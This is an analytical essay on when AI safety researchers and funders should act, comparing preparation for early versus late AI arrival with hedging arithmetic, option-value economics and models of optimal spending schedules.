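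Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if automation comes in 2035. To do equal good if it comes in 2027, the researcher would have to cut the risk by 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. This comparison doesn't account for how likely each date is.

The correction is small. Dividing the 2015 result of 3.3 by 1.29 or 1.54 gives 2.6 or 2.1, which still favours preparing for an early arrival, whereas the estimates of total resources alone differ by a factor of about 20. The authors put little weight on the figures and warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the earliest date first. They see the main point as conceptual: funders should count the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk.

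### Different advice for researchers, funders and reformers

Taylor and MacAskill suggest that different people plan for different arrival dates. If AI arrives very soon, they expect a shortage of capable people rather than money, because there would be too little time to start the organisations and train the staff needed to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully. They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once could reduce the risk so much more in early scenarios that this outweighs the better future expected if AI arrives in 2035.

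They think funders should aim closer to 2035, which would let them build up their spending gradually. Progress after automation would probably also be slower, which could give funders time to pay for large amounts of work by human-level AI under human control. It would be far easier to spend large sums on that work than on hiring people.

They treat separately the work that would improve the future if AI does not take over, such as preventing coups or protecting public debate. Its value is

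improvement in the future × chance of avoiding a takeover

and they expect the chance of avoiding a takeover to be higher for later dates, because more people will have worked on safety and society will have had more time to adjust. Suppose that chance is 60% for an early arrival and 85% for a late one (invented numbers). A reform that makes the surviving future 10% better is worth 6 points in the early case and 8.5 in the late one. They are unsure whether reformers could achieve more or less at a later date, since safety specialists will probably have less influence over AI projects by then. They tentatively advise aiming such work at arrivals more than ten years away.

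These dates also limit which projects are feasible. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques suit an early arrival. Reaching out to students, supporting early-career politicians and building a safety field in China all need more time. A project aimed at a 2027 arrival now has to deliver within about a year, so most research grants are already too late for that scenario, however much leverage it offers.

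### The case for concentrating on early arrival

In a comment on the Forethought essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Ord that people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates, but thinks most people should still focus on early arrival. He gives about a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five. On his forecast, early scenarios would deserve priority even if work on them had little extra leverage.

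He still believes there is good reason to focus on early arrivals. The problem is neglected now, and an early arrival would happen in a world much like today's, so people can aim their work more accurately. He also expects early arrivals to be more dangerous, and thinks most safety work achieves more where there is more danger to reduce. People may also think more clearly about a concrete near-term problem than about a remote one.

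Levin tries to quantify this in Multiplier, the newsletter of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He uses the dates of the most important decisions about AI instead of the technology's arrival date. Some of these decisions will come before the technology reaches a given level, and others will come after. Greenblatt endorsed the percentages in the second column, and Levin supplied the leverage figures.

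| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The weighting moves the period before 2029 from the smallest share to the largest. Levin applies this to a student who could work in policy from January 2027, or spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree and be 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. Without the weighting, a student who takes the degree gives up the 15% of decisions that come before 2029 and gains 0.4 × 45% = 18%, so the degree is slightly better. With the weighting, the loss is three times as large and the degree is clearly worse.

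The degree is worth taking only if leverage before 2029 is less than 18/15 = 1.2 times what it is in the following eight years. Levin's figure of 3 comes from a 2024 survey inside Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and he says it may be completely wrong, but the degree would still be a mistake at any figure above 1.2. Levin doesn't conclude that the field should shift towards early dates, since he suspects that it already divides its effort in roughly these proportions.

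### Hedging without betting everything on an early date

In the Forethought essay, Ord advises hedging, which he describes as giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. The direct-work model can show how much more attention to give it.

Suppose a field has 100 units of effort to divide now between preparing for an early arrival, which has a 30% chance, and a late one, which has a 70% chance (all the numbers here are invented). An extra unit of effort on either scenario is worth that scenario's probability divided by the total effort on it. The division is best when the next unit is worth the same in both scenarios, so each scenario's share of the effort should equal its probability. If nobody else is involved, the field should put 30 units into early arrival and 70 into late.

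Now suppose that newcomers will add 100 units before a late arrival but cannot help with an early one. The total is then 200 units, and 30% of that is 60, so the field should put 60 of its present units into preparing for early arrival and 40 into preparing for late arrival. If newcomers were going to add 300 units, the 30% share would be 120 units, which is more than the field has now, so it should put everything into preparing for early arrival.

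A field can spend too much on early arrival. If the field in the example already spends 80 of its 100 units on early arrival, the next unit is worth 0.3/80 = 0.0038 if spent on early arrival and 0.7/120 = 0.0058 if spent on late arrival. The next grant should then go to late arrival, even though the probability of each scenario has not changed.

Ord suspects that something like this has happened among people who already work on AI risk. He thinks they hedge strongly against an early arrival and may even be betting on one, though he admits that nobody can see the full range of their work. He recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge more. So the same person can consistently advise a ministry to prepare for an early arrival and a safety foundation to fund more work for a late one.

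In 2015, Cotton-Barratt expected the opposite bias, with too few people preparing for an early arrival. If an early arrival has a 1% chance, the people who prepare for it will seem to have wasted their time 99 times out of 100, and few want to risk twenty years of their lives on that. Now that many specialists forecast an early arrival, the fear of embarrassment may discourage people less.

### Working for a world that will have changed

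A plan for a late arrival has to work in conditions that nobody can describe well. Ord imagines AI arriving in 2028, probably with the same American president, the same leading companies and similar technology to today's. By 2035 the president will be someone as yet unknown, and today's leading companies may have collapsed after a bubble burst. American controls on chip exports may have backfired, because China will have had thirteen years to build its own chip industry. Unemployment may be above 10% and voters may be furious about AI, so governments may consider laws that are unthinkable today.

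Planners can prepare for a late arrival without predicting how conditions will change. Ord suggests being more open to ideas that would fail under present conditions and less attached to plans that rely on particular people or firms. He would also be less willing to compromise to please whoever is in charge now. A foundation preparing for a late arrival would therefore do better to fund a general method for testing AI systems than a detailed agreement with one company.

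Ord also gives examples of how much slow work can achieve. He and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 have joined. Ten years ago, he did not understand what the researcher Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. In both cases early work led to more work, as in the growth model. Both examples are successes, however, and Ord does not say how many similar attempts failed, which a funder would need to know to estimate the average result.

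Some AI safety researchers want more work that would help only if AI arrives in 20 to 50 years. Many people lack skills that would help within five years but could contribute to a longer project instead of worrying. Some of the most ambitious proposals also need decades, such as research on raising human intelligence so that more capable people might solve safety problems that today's researchers can't.

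The forecasts do not rule out slow projects. By the calculation used earlier for Ord's book, a twenty-year project would have to do about 1.5 times as much good as a quick one if we use the Forecasting Research Institute panel's probabilities, and about 3 times as much if we use the curve fitted to Ord's. If the chance of arrival within twenty years were 90%, it would have to do ten times as much. Funders who dismiss slow projects because "AI is coming too soon" should say which of these numbers they are assuming.

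The same researchers also see a coordination problem. Suppose ten foundations all agree that 60% of the field's money should go to preparing for an early arrival and 40% to preparing for a late one. If each foundation funds only the few best projects on its list, and those all prepare for an early arrival, projects for a late arrival get nothing. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and the foundations see no good ones to support. Each foundation can avoid this by checking what the others have funded before it ranks its own options.

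### What the disagreement turns on

The case for preparing for an early arrival depends on whether a small effort can succeed. The direct-work model assumes that even a little work has some chance, which makes neglected scenarios attractive. Suppose instead that the problem needs at least 1,000 researcher-years, and that people can complete only 500 before an early arrival. Another researcher-year spent preparing for an early arrival would then achieve nothing, so the foundation should prepare for a later one even if early arrival is more likely. Similarly, Greenblatt's view that dangerous scenarios offer more leverage holds only while people can still reduce the danger.

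The choice also depends on how useful work designed for one arrival would be if the other happened. Greenblatt thinks that early-arrival work carries over well if AI arrives late, and that late-arrival work carries over less well if AI arrives early. Small differences in carryover can decide which kind of work is better. In the growth model's 2015 result, a unit of early work is worth 0.66 and a unit of late work is worth 1. These values change if, to use invented figures, early work also does half as much good as late work when arrival is late, and late work does a tenth as much good as early work when arrival is early. The totals are then 1.16 for early work and about 1.07 for late work, so early work is better. The Forethought authors agree that people who prepare for an early arrival build a research community that can later turn to other problems, but they add that some slow work has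 to start now to be ready in time.

Some work to prepare for an early arrival does harm if the technology arrives late. Cotton-Barratt and Ord worry that people who seem certain of an early date will lose the public's trust when that date passes without the technology arriving. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign built around arrival by 2028 does 100 units of good if the technology arrives by then and 30 units of harm if it doesn't. The expected good equals the expected harm when the probability of arrival by 2028 is 30/130, or about 23%. Below that probability, a campaign that admits the uncertainty would be better even if it attracted less attention.

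Whether to prepare for an early or a late arrival also depends on the purpose of the work. Greenblatt and the Forethought authors broadly agree that a specialist who can start today on preventing an AI takeover should think mainly about early arrival. The counterargument Greenblatt takes most seriously is that a large share of the field should instead try to improve the future that follows, and that this work has more leverage if AI arrives late. He doubts both claims but is very unsure. A foundation that accepts them could share his forecast and still spend most of its money preparing for an arrival in the 2040s.

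## Acting now or waiting to learn more

A foundation that can't tell whether to prepare for an early or a late arrival may decide to wait until it knows more. Waiting saves its money for a later grant that can use what people have learned about the technology by then, but the technology may arrive before the foundation makes that grant.

### Why waiting can be worth something

The theory started with decisions about developing wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible development. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a version in which a government can develop the land now, or leave it and decide again later, when it will know what each choice is worth.

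Suppose, with invented numbers, that development brings 12 in the first period. In the second period it turns out to be either 50 better than preservation or 30 worse, with equal chances, for an average of 10. An analyst who works only with averages gets 12 + 10 = 22 for developing now and 10 for developing later, and recommends developing now. But a government that waits will develop only if the news is good, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. The analyst missed 15 units:

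option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0) = 25 − 10 = 15

B is the second-period benefit of development over preservation. The first term is the value of choosing after the news, and the second is the value of choosing before it. The difference is never negative, because a government can ignore what it has learned.

Twenty years later, Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* explained the same reasoning in detail for firms. A company that could build a factory today may do better to wait and see whether the price of its product rises. Simulations in McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986) found that, for reasonable parameter values, a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. That threshold would be lower for a funder, because the technology might arrive during the wait and wipe out the benefit.

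The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists three conditions for the argument to hold: an uncertain outcome, an irreversible commitment, and an opportunity to learn more. Fisher stresses the last. If the foundation will know no more in five years than it does today, it gains nothing by postponing the decision.

### When a missed deadline can't be undone

The same reasoning can favour acting now. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) considers a lake that is filling with nutrients from sewage. Beyond some point, which nobody can identify in advance, another species may replace the trout, and the trout won't return even if the water becomes clean. If a government controls the pollution and then learns that the lake was safe, it can let the pollution resume, but if it waits, it may learn that the lake was close to that point only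 after the trout are gone for good.

Their correction for future learning therefore has two parts:

adjustment in favour of acting now = value of later information if we act − value of later information if we wait

In the decision to develop wild land, the first term is zero because development leaves nothing to decide, so the adjustment favours waiting. For the lake, the second term may be smaller. Deciding whether to act early on a dangerous technology involves both problems, because the foundation can't recover the money it spends and can't go back and prepare once the technology has arrived.

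Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives a numerical example in which acting now and waiting are almost equally good. A policy that ends the emissions of a pollutant costs $2 billion, which society can't recover, and prevents damage worth $2.5 billion on average. The policy passes the ordinary test, since its expected benefit exceeds its cost. But the damage, now $20 a ton each year, will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with equal chances, and the government will know which in ten years. Waiting saves an expected $1.33 billion in costs and adds $1.24 billion in damage, so waiting is slightly better. If the pollutant disappears at 1% a year instead of 2%, the added damage rises to $1.49 billion and the government should act at once.

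Pindyck also widens the possible damage to $0 or $40 a ton while keeping the average at $20. With the original 2% rate, waiting is then better by about $500 million. A government that had already paid would regret it only if damage turned out to be low, and the lower damage in that case makes waiting more valuable. A worse worst case therefore does not by itself justify acting sooner if the best case has improved by as much.

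### Collingridge's dilemma

If the early action is a rule, another disadvantage of waiting is that technologies become harder to change as people come to depend on them. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and users have a stake in keeping the technology as it is. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, wrote in 1980 that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," in a passage that Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) reprints. His example was the car, whose design people could easily have changed in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

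Suppose a rule is worth 60 if it targets the right activity and nothing if it doesn't (these figures are also invented). If a government passes it today, it costs 10 and has a 50% chance of being right, for a net value of 0.5 × 60 − 10 = 20. In ten years the government would have a 90% chance of being right, but overcoming the industry's resistance would raise the cost to 40, for a net value of 0.9 × 60 − 40 = 14. The government should therefore pass the rule now, even though the rule has a 50% chance of targeting the wrong activity.

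*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that industrial countries have often controlled technology quite well over about forty years, even though Collingridge's dilemma, taken literally, means that it is always either too early or too late to do so. New machines frequently do harm in familiar ways. For example, a completely new engine can emit pollutants that chemists have understood for decades. Nuclear power and aviation are harder to analyse, but skilled organisations run them with several layers of protection. Control has also been easier when the danger came from scientific research itself.

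Governments have struggled more with newly discovered kinds of harm, with risks that depend on how people use a product, and with loosely defined technologies, which the article says include AI. Even some of the successes came late. Regulators started limiting pollution from cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. The article counts this as a success only if the environment can withstand the damage done before regulation takes effect. Regulating late might not work for a technology that could do sudden, permanent damage.

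### A programme that can run only once

An invented example combines the two kinds of irreversibility. A foundation can run a programme once, at a cost of 10. If it runs the programme now, the programme yields 40 if the technology arrives early and 12 if it arrives late. If the foundation waits, it will know more, and the programme will yield 30 if the technology arrives late. If the technology arrives early, the foundation will get nothing, but it will also have spent nothing.

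| Choice | Net value if arrival is early | Net value if arrival is late | Expected net value at a 30% chance of early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run now | 40 − 10 = 30 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 10.4 |
| Wait | 0 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 14 |

Waiting wins by 14 to 10.4. If p is the chance of early arrival, the two choices are equal when

30p + 2(1 − p) = 20(1 − p), so p = 18/48 = 37.5%

Above 37.5%, the foundation should run the programme now.

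Learning accounts for 12.6 of the 14 that waiting is worth. If the foundation learned nothing, the later programme would still yield only 12 from a late arrival, and waiting would be worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4.

Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* that economists use "option value" for two different numbers here. Arrow and Fisher's is the value that learning adds if the foundation waits, which is 12.6. Dixit and Pindyck's is the value that the freedom to wait adds to the better of acting now and never acting, which is 14 − 10.4 = 3.6. Fisher had argued that the two were equivalent, but confusing them can lead to the wrong decision. A foundation that subtracted 3.6 from the 10.4 it expects from acting now would get 6.8 and wrongly go ahead. The 3.6 already accounts for the value of acting now, so the foundation should wait whenever Dixit and Pindyck's value is above zero.

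Some people prefer the plan they would regret least. In the example, waiting leaves the foundation 30 worse off if arrival is early, while acting now leaves it 18 worse off if arrival is late. Someone minimising their greatest possible regret would therefore run the programme now, even if the chance of early arrival were only 1%. The summary of Ord's interview with Wiblin lists minimising regret, instead of maximising impact, as a mistake.

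Now suppose that an early arrival has a 50% chance of giving a warning, and that a foundation that has waited can then run a hurried version of the programme that yields 25. This adds 0.5 × (25 − 10) = 7.5 to the value of waiting in the early case. The break-even chance becomes

30p + 2(1 − p) = 7.5p + 20(1 − p), so p = 18/40.5 = about 44%

The example assumes that the warning never sounds when arrival is late. If it does, the foundation runs the programme too soon and gets 12 instead of 30. At a 30% chance of early arrival, the foundation should ignore a warning that sounds in more than about 18% of late-arrival cases.

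### Which work to do early

The break-even chance depends on how much a project improves with delay, which varies with the kind of work. In the July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord identified five effects of timing on efforts to prevent human extinction and similar disasters.

| Consideration | Best timing | Work it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness: people see distant threats poorly | Later | Research on a specific risk or technique |
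| Course setting: a change of direction pays off more the sooner it happens | Earlier | Comparing risks and strategies |
| Self-improvement: people have longer to use a lasting gain in ability | Earlier | Degrees, training, better management |
| Growth: resources can produce more resources | Earlier | Investment, fundraising, recruiting |
| Serial depth: each stage has to wait for the one before | Earlier, by an uncertain amount | Deep research with many dependent steps |

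Early work can be wasted because it is hard to foresee which problems will matter. A researcher might spend ten years working to make self-improving AI safer, then discover that another risk was more important or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, but that an early hour spent recruiting might bring in a hundred hours of later work. These were his rough judgements, made without data, and he warned that a movement that grows too quickly can lose its values or collapse.

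Money, political influence and committed supporters are less likely to be wasted on the wrong problem, because people can redirect them when the real problem becomes clearer. Ord therefore recommended building up these resources first and leaving most specialist research until later. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, earns the subject academic respect or gives new supporters something concrete. He was least sure about serial depth, the extent to which work must be done in sequence. Deep research may require many successive steps, but the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

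Ord's 2014 advice assumed plenty of time. Expert surveys then gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, 25 to 35 years away. Ord's median estimate for transformative AI is now only twelve years away. Something that grows by 10% a year becomes about seventeen times as large in thirty years, but only about three times as large in twelve. The threat is also easier to see now. By Ord's reasoning, direct research should therefore get a larger share of the effort than it did in 2014, although growth and training still have time to produce results unless AI arrives very early.

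### Whether the knowledge will come in time

All of this assumes that people will learn something useful before the technology arrives. Ord expects the uncertainty about AI to last until only crude responses are possible. Even the arrival may be hard to recognise. In the Forethought essay, he compares it to hiking up into a cloud, where the mist thickens so gradually that nobody can say exactly when they entered. In February 2026, an article in *Nature* argued that existing AI already counted as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher, but he agrees that the question is open.

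The foundation can manage with evidence short of certainty, though, if it is strong enough to change the decision and comes early enough to act on. AI forecasters have responded to evidence. According to a graph from 80,000 Hours that Ord reproduces, the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5 within a five-year period. In surveys of AI researchers, the expected wait fell by about 30% between 2022 and 2023. These changes would have shown a waiting foundation that early arrival was a serious possibility.

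But the forecasts did not become much more precise. The researchers' combined answers still ranged from years to centuries. Individual forecasts have also moved both earlier and later. In 2023, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs was 2027. He then moved it to a later date, and in 2026 his group moved its forecasts earlier again. A foundation that had responded to the first forecast by acting immediately might have rushed a programme that would have been better with more preparation.

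The strongest recent warning is METR's report on Anthropic, the main reason the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If they are right, the report came about a year ahead. A year might be enough for an emergency plan or a short policy project, but it is far too little for five years of research. The report also surprised the people who were watching most closely, and a government might reasonably hesitate for much of that year because outsiders can't check all the evidence.

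Accidents can also serve as warnings. Airlines track failures that kill nobody, and aviation has been very safe for decades. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that people learn most from operating experience when a system is stable, and know least just after a major innovation. AI systems change quickly, so people may learn little about the next generation from an incident involving the current one. An incident can also show that a kind of harm is possible without indicating when a much larger version will occur.

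On this evidence, useful warnings about AI are possible, but a funder should expect them to be short and disputed. Suppose Ord is right and, for the programme in the example, the warning leaves time for only a crude response that yields 12 instead of 25. The break-even chance of early arrival is then about 38%, compared with 44% for the more useful warning. The kind of warning changes the decision only if the foundation's estimate of that chance lies between 38% and 44%. If "early" means within five years, the distributions applied earlier to the research project give chances of 8%, 21% and 70%. A foundation using either of the first two should wait, and one using the third should act now, whichever kind of warning it expects.

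### Starting without giving up the choice

The foundation often has options between running the whole programme now and doing nothing. If it does nothing, it may not learn what it is waiting to find out, because some facts about the effects of a drug or a safety method become known only when somebody tries it. *Quasi-Option Value*, a reply to a critic of Arrow and Fisher, points out that in their model, by contrast, information arrives with time, whatever anyone does about the land.

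Suppose that in the programme example, nobody else will produce the better knowledge. Waiting is then worth 1.4, so the foundation should run the programme now, which is worth 10.4. But if it can get the same knowledge from a small trial that costs 2, its best plan is to run the trial and wait, which is worth 14 − 2 = 12. If the trial has less than about an 87% chance of producing the knowledge, running the full programme now is still better.

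A staged grant can provide some protection while the foundation learns. Suppose the programme's cost of 10 includes 3 for recruiting and equipping a team, and that the team alone would yield 15 if the technology arrives early. The foundation could pay the 3 now and the remaining 7 later, once it knows more. At a 30% chance of early arrival, this is worth

0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × (30 − 7) − 3 = 17.6

That is better than both waiting (14) and running the full programme now (10.4). With these figures, the full programme is the better choice only if the chance of early arrival is above 50%.

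The staged grant does so well partly because the later programme can use the same team. If arrival is late, the foundation would have spent the 3 anyway, so hiring early adds to the total cost only if arrival is early. The team is worth hiring now if it would yield more than 3 when arrival is early. If the foundation had to hire different people later, the team would have to yield more than 10 when arrival is early. This is a reason to pay for people who can test many kinds of AI system, or for data that several projects could use, before paying for a detailed answer to one version of the problem. Ord recommended flexible resources for a similar reason.

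The foundation should state at the start which result, or which change in the forecasts, would justify the other 7.

Governments can build the same flexibility into rules. In the earlier example, a rule passed today was worth 20 and had an even chance of targeting the wrong activity. Suppose the law lets a regulator correct the target later at a cost of 5, and that the corrected rule is worth 40 rather than 60 because some harm has already happened. The rule's value rises to 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (40 − 5) − 10 = 37.5. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends controls of this kind, which regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn. It acknowledges that such rules would move some decisions from elected legislators to technical experts, and that companies would need a way to challenge them.

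## Spreading a fund over the years before arrival

A foundation that has set money aside for preparation can spread its spending over several years instead of spending it all now or saving it all. If it does, it has to decide how fast to spend.

### Two payments

Suppose the foundation has a fund B and two dates on which to spend it. Whatever it doesn't spend on the first date grows by a factor g before the second. With probability p, the technology arrives between the two dates and the unspent money comes too late. Otherwise it arrives after the second date, when the foundation has spent everything. The value of the preparation is the natural logarithm of total spending by arrival, so every doubling of the total adds the same amount. If the first payment is x, then

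expected value = p × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(x + g(B − x))

A slightly larger first payment adds p/x to the expected value through the first term. It also reduces the second term, because a unit spent now counts once in the late total but would have counted g times if the foundation had saved it. The best payment makes the gain equal to the loss:

p/x = (1 − p)(g − 1) / (gB − (g − 1)x)

Solving for x gives

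x = B × p × g/(g − 1), capped at B

Here gB is the most the foundation could spend by a late arrival, which it reaches by saving everything at first. Each unit it spends now lowers that total by g − 1, and the best plan gives up a fraction p of gB. Suppose B = 100 and g = 2, so gB is 200. If p is 0.2, the foundation gives up 20% of 200, or 40. Each unit spent now lowers the total by 1, so it spends 40 now and saves the other 60, which grows to 120 to spend later. With the same B and g, it spends everything now if p is 0.5 or more.

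The cap applies once p reaches 1 − 1/g, the break-even arrival chance from earlier for projects that are equally good now and later. Below that chance, saving the whole fund was better in the earlier comparison, because every unit of money was assumed to have the same effect. With diminishing returns, the foundation splits the fund instead.

The next table applies the formula to a fund of 100 and two dates ten years apart. It uses the chances of arrival within ten years from earlier sections, which came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the curve fitted to Ord's forecast.

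| Growth of unspent money | First payment at a 16% chance (panel) | First payment at a 43% chance (Ord) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 63 | 100 |
| 5% a year | 41 | 100 |
| 7% a year | 33 | 87 |
| 10% a year | 26 | 70 |

Paying out moderately too much or too little now loses little value. In the example with p = 0.2, paying out 40 now is as good as a guaranteed total of 121 at arrival, compared with 116 for paying out 20 and 118 for paying out 60. Paying out all 100 now would lose much more.

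### Planning decade by decade

A 2021 model applies the same trade-off to AI safety research, with a funder deciding how much to spend each decade for two centuries. The date of AGI and the amount of research needed to make it safe are both uncertain, each with a lognormal distribution. In the model, everyone dies if AGI arrives before the research is finished. Otherwise, the funder's payoff is the logarithm of the money left, since there will still be good uses for it.

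If the median arrival date is about thirty years away, the best plan in this model spends around 3% of the fund a year, and less after the median has passed. If the median is a century away, the plan spends nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. Even if the median is ten years away, it spends only 5% a year in the first decade.

These rates are low partly because leftover money has value. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the best plan spent a much larger share of the fund each decade, or all of it in some conditions. Before choosing a rate, a foundation therefore has to decide what its money could do after arrival.

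The same program can treat people's working time as the fund. Suppose the field has 1% of the capacity it needs, recruiting and training enlarge it by 20% a year, and the median arrival date is 2050. The best plan then puts everyone into recruiting and training until 2050, and afterwards devotes about 30% of each decade's labour to research.

### A model of money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a much more detailed model. A single funder controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk. Each year it divides its spending between research, which includes technical knowledge and skilled people, and influence over AI development, which includes personal connections and policy. Writing M for money, R for research and I for influence, with a prime for the yearly rate of change, the equations are

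M′ = r × M − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^η_R × R^α_R − λ_R × R

I′ = x_I^η_I × I^α_I × c − λ_I × I

Unspent money grows at the rate r. The authors guessed that r was 20% a year at the time and would fall to 8.5%. x_R and x_I are the amounts spent on research and influence each year.

The exponents η set how fast returns diminish within a year. At the authors' guess of 0.3 for research, doubling a year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Spending 10 a year for ten years therefore produces about five times as much as spending 100 in a single year. The two-payment model leaves out this effect because its results depend only on total spending. The exponent for influence is 0.2, which is an even stronger reason to spread the money out.

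The exponents α measure how much existing work makes new work cheaper or more expensive. The authors set α to zero for research and to 0.3 for influence, since people who already have a good reputation find it easier to gain more access. The rates λ measure decay. The authors guessed that research loses 3% of its value a year and influence 25%, so half of any influence is gone in under three years. The amount of influence a dollar buys, c, falls as competition grows. They put it at 60% of its 2015 level in 2022 and expected it to fall eventually to 2%.

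Research and influence together determine how prepared the field is:

S = (γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight γ is the importance of research relative to influence, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1, research and influence are perfect substitutes, and at very low values the scarcer one limits the outcome. The authors chose ρ = 0.3 because they saw the problem as mainly technical but doubted that anyone could solve it without influencing the developers.

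The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at a given moment is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This curve is S-shaped. The constant l is its steepness, and S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance. An extra unit of preparedness helps a field most near S₀ and helps little when the field is poorly prepared or already well prepared.

The funder chooses its spending to maximise

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

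This is the usual expected value, summed continuously over all arrival dates. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, covers other catastrophes that could make the work useless. At that rate, success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as success in 2022. A computer then searches for the best schedule, but it may not find it.

### Between 5% and 35% a year

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three levels of difficulty and three median arrival dates. The second column of the table is calculated from their settings. Each of the last three columns gives the approximate share of capital to spend per year up to 2030, followed by the improvement in U over a schedule that always spends 2% on research and 2% on influence.

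| Difficulty (chance of success if AGI arrived at once) | Extra preparedness needed for an even chance | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 5 units | 25%; gain 38% | 18%; gain 18% | 15%; gain 12% |
| Medium (10%) | 22 units | 30%; gain 39% | 12%; gain 15% | 10%; gain 12% |
| Hard (4%) | 64 units | 35%; gain 12% | 8%; gain 6% | 5–6.5%; gain 2% |

The gains are relative, so a gain of 15% would raise a 30% chance of success under the constant schedule to 34.5%. The authors call these figures lower bounds because better schedules may exist. For medium difficulty and a 2040 median, however, their post gives inconsistent gains of 15% in the table and around 30% in the discussion. The best schedule is usually 5–15% better than spending only the investment returns and keeping the fund constant.

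Spending should be faster when arrival is expected earlier, at every level of difficulty. A harder problem favors faster spending if the median arrival date is 2030, but more saving if the median is later. The S-shaped curve probably explains the saving, since a funder on its flat lower part with decades to spare gains by letting the money grow until it can pay for moving up the steep part.

Sometimes the best schedule is a bet on a less likely arrival date. In the model, the funder "wagers" on a late arrival, holding money back although AGI will probably come soon, only when three conditions hold. Success must be unlikely now but much more likely at a level of preparedness the funder can reach in a few decades, other catastrophes must be improbable, and influence must either stay affordable or matter little. The funder wagers on an early arrival when research can't replace influence and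 influence either decays quickly or soon becomes expensive. Buying influence early for a late arrival would then be wasteful, but the funder can still buy enough to matter if AGI arrives early. Cook and Corlouer want more work on wagering on an early arrival, because the chance to do so will pass.

### What warnings and forecasts are worth

The results above assume that nobody gets advance notice. Cook and Corlouer also tried a warning that tells the funder exactly when AGI will arrive. A six-month warning raised U by 36% if the funder could spend 10% of its money in that time, and a one-year warning raised it by 56% if the funder could spend 20%. To their surprise, the warning also made it worthwhile to spend faster beforehand. One likely reason is that, in their settings, last-minute work achieves more when it can build on earlier research and influence.

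These two figures are less reliable than the rest. The authors expected money to have little effect on research after a warning, so they lowered the exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. A reviewer pointed out that the result then depends on the unit of money. If the funder spends $800 million a year and the model counts in millions, research slows to about a fifth of its earlier speed after the warning, because 800^0.3 is 7.4 and 800^0.05 is 1.4. If the model counts in billions, research speeds up slightly, because 0.8^0.3 is 0.94 and 0.8^0.05 is 0.99. Cook replied that working in millions at least kept the effect in the intended direction, and that the main results don't include a warning. A funder can safely conclude that a usable warning would be valuable, but not that it would be worth 36%.

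A better forecast can also improve the spending schedule. In the follow-up *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) compared an early forecast (median 2027) with Metaculus's forecast at the time (median 2039). If a funder is nearly certain of the later forecast, then learns that the earlier one is right and changes its spending, it gains about 40%, although the post's worked example gives 35%. A funder who makes the opposite correction gains about 20%. But elsewhere in the post, Cook finds that funders who were wrongly confident of an early date gain the most, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

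Both percentages apply to a funder who starts out almost certain and wrong. A funder whose confidence in either forecast changes by less than ten percentage points gains almost nothing by changing its plan.

The two-payment model shows why. Suppose a foundation with the fund of 100 that doubles thinks the chance of early arrival is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. Without further information, it should act on 30% and pay out 60. Learning which figure is right would be worth as much as adding 11% to the fund. If the two figures are 25% and 35%, learning which is right is worth only 0.6%, because paying 50 or 70 instead of 60 hardly changes the result. So a foundation should pay for forecasting research only if it might change the foundation's estimate a great deal.

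### Reasons to doubt the recommended rates

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had sometimes spent no more than five minutes on one. A month after publication, he reran it with most of the inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The best schedule with a constant rate spent 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best schedule spent about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. These runs used few samples, but they suggest that a funder unsure of all the inputs should spend much less each year than the upper end of the 5–35% range, and that the constant 4% schedule is reasonable.

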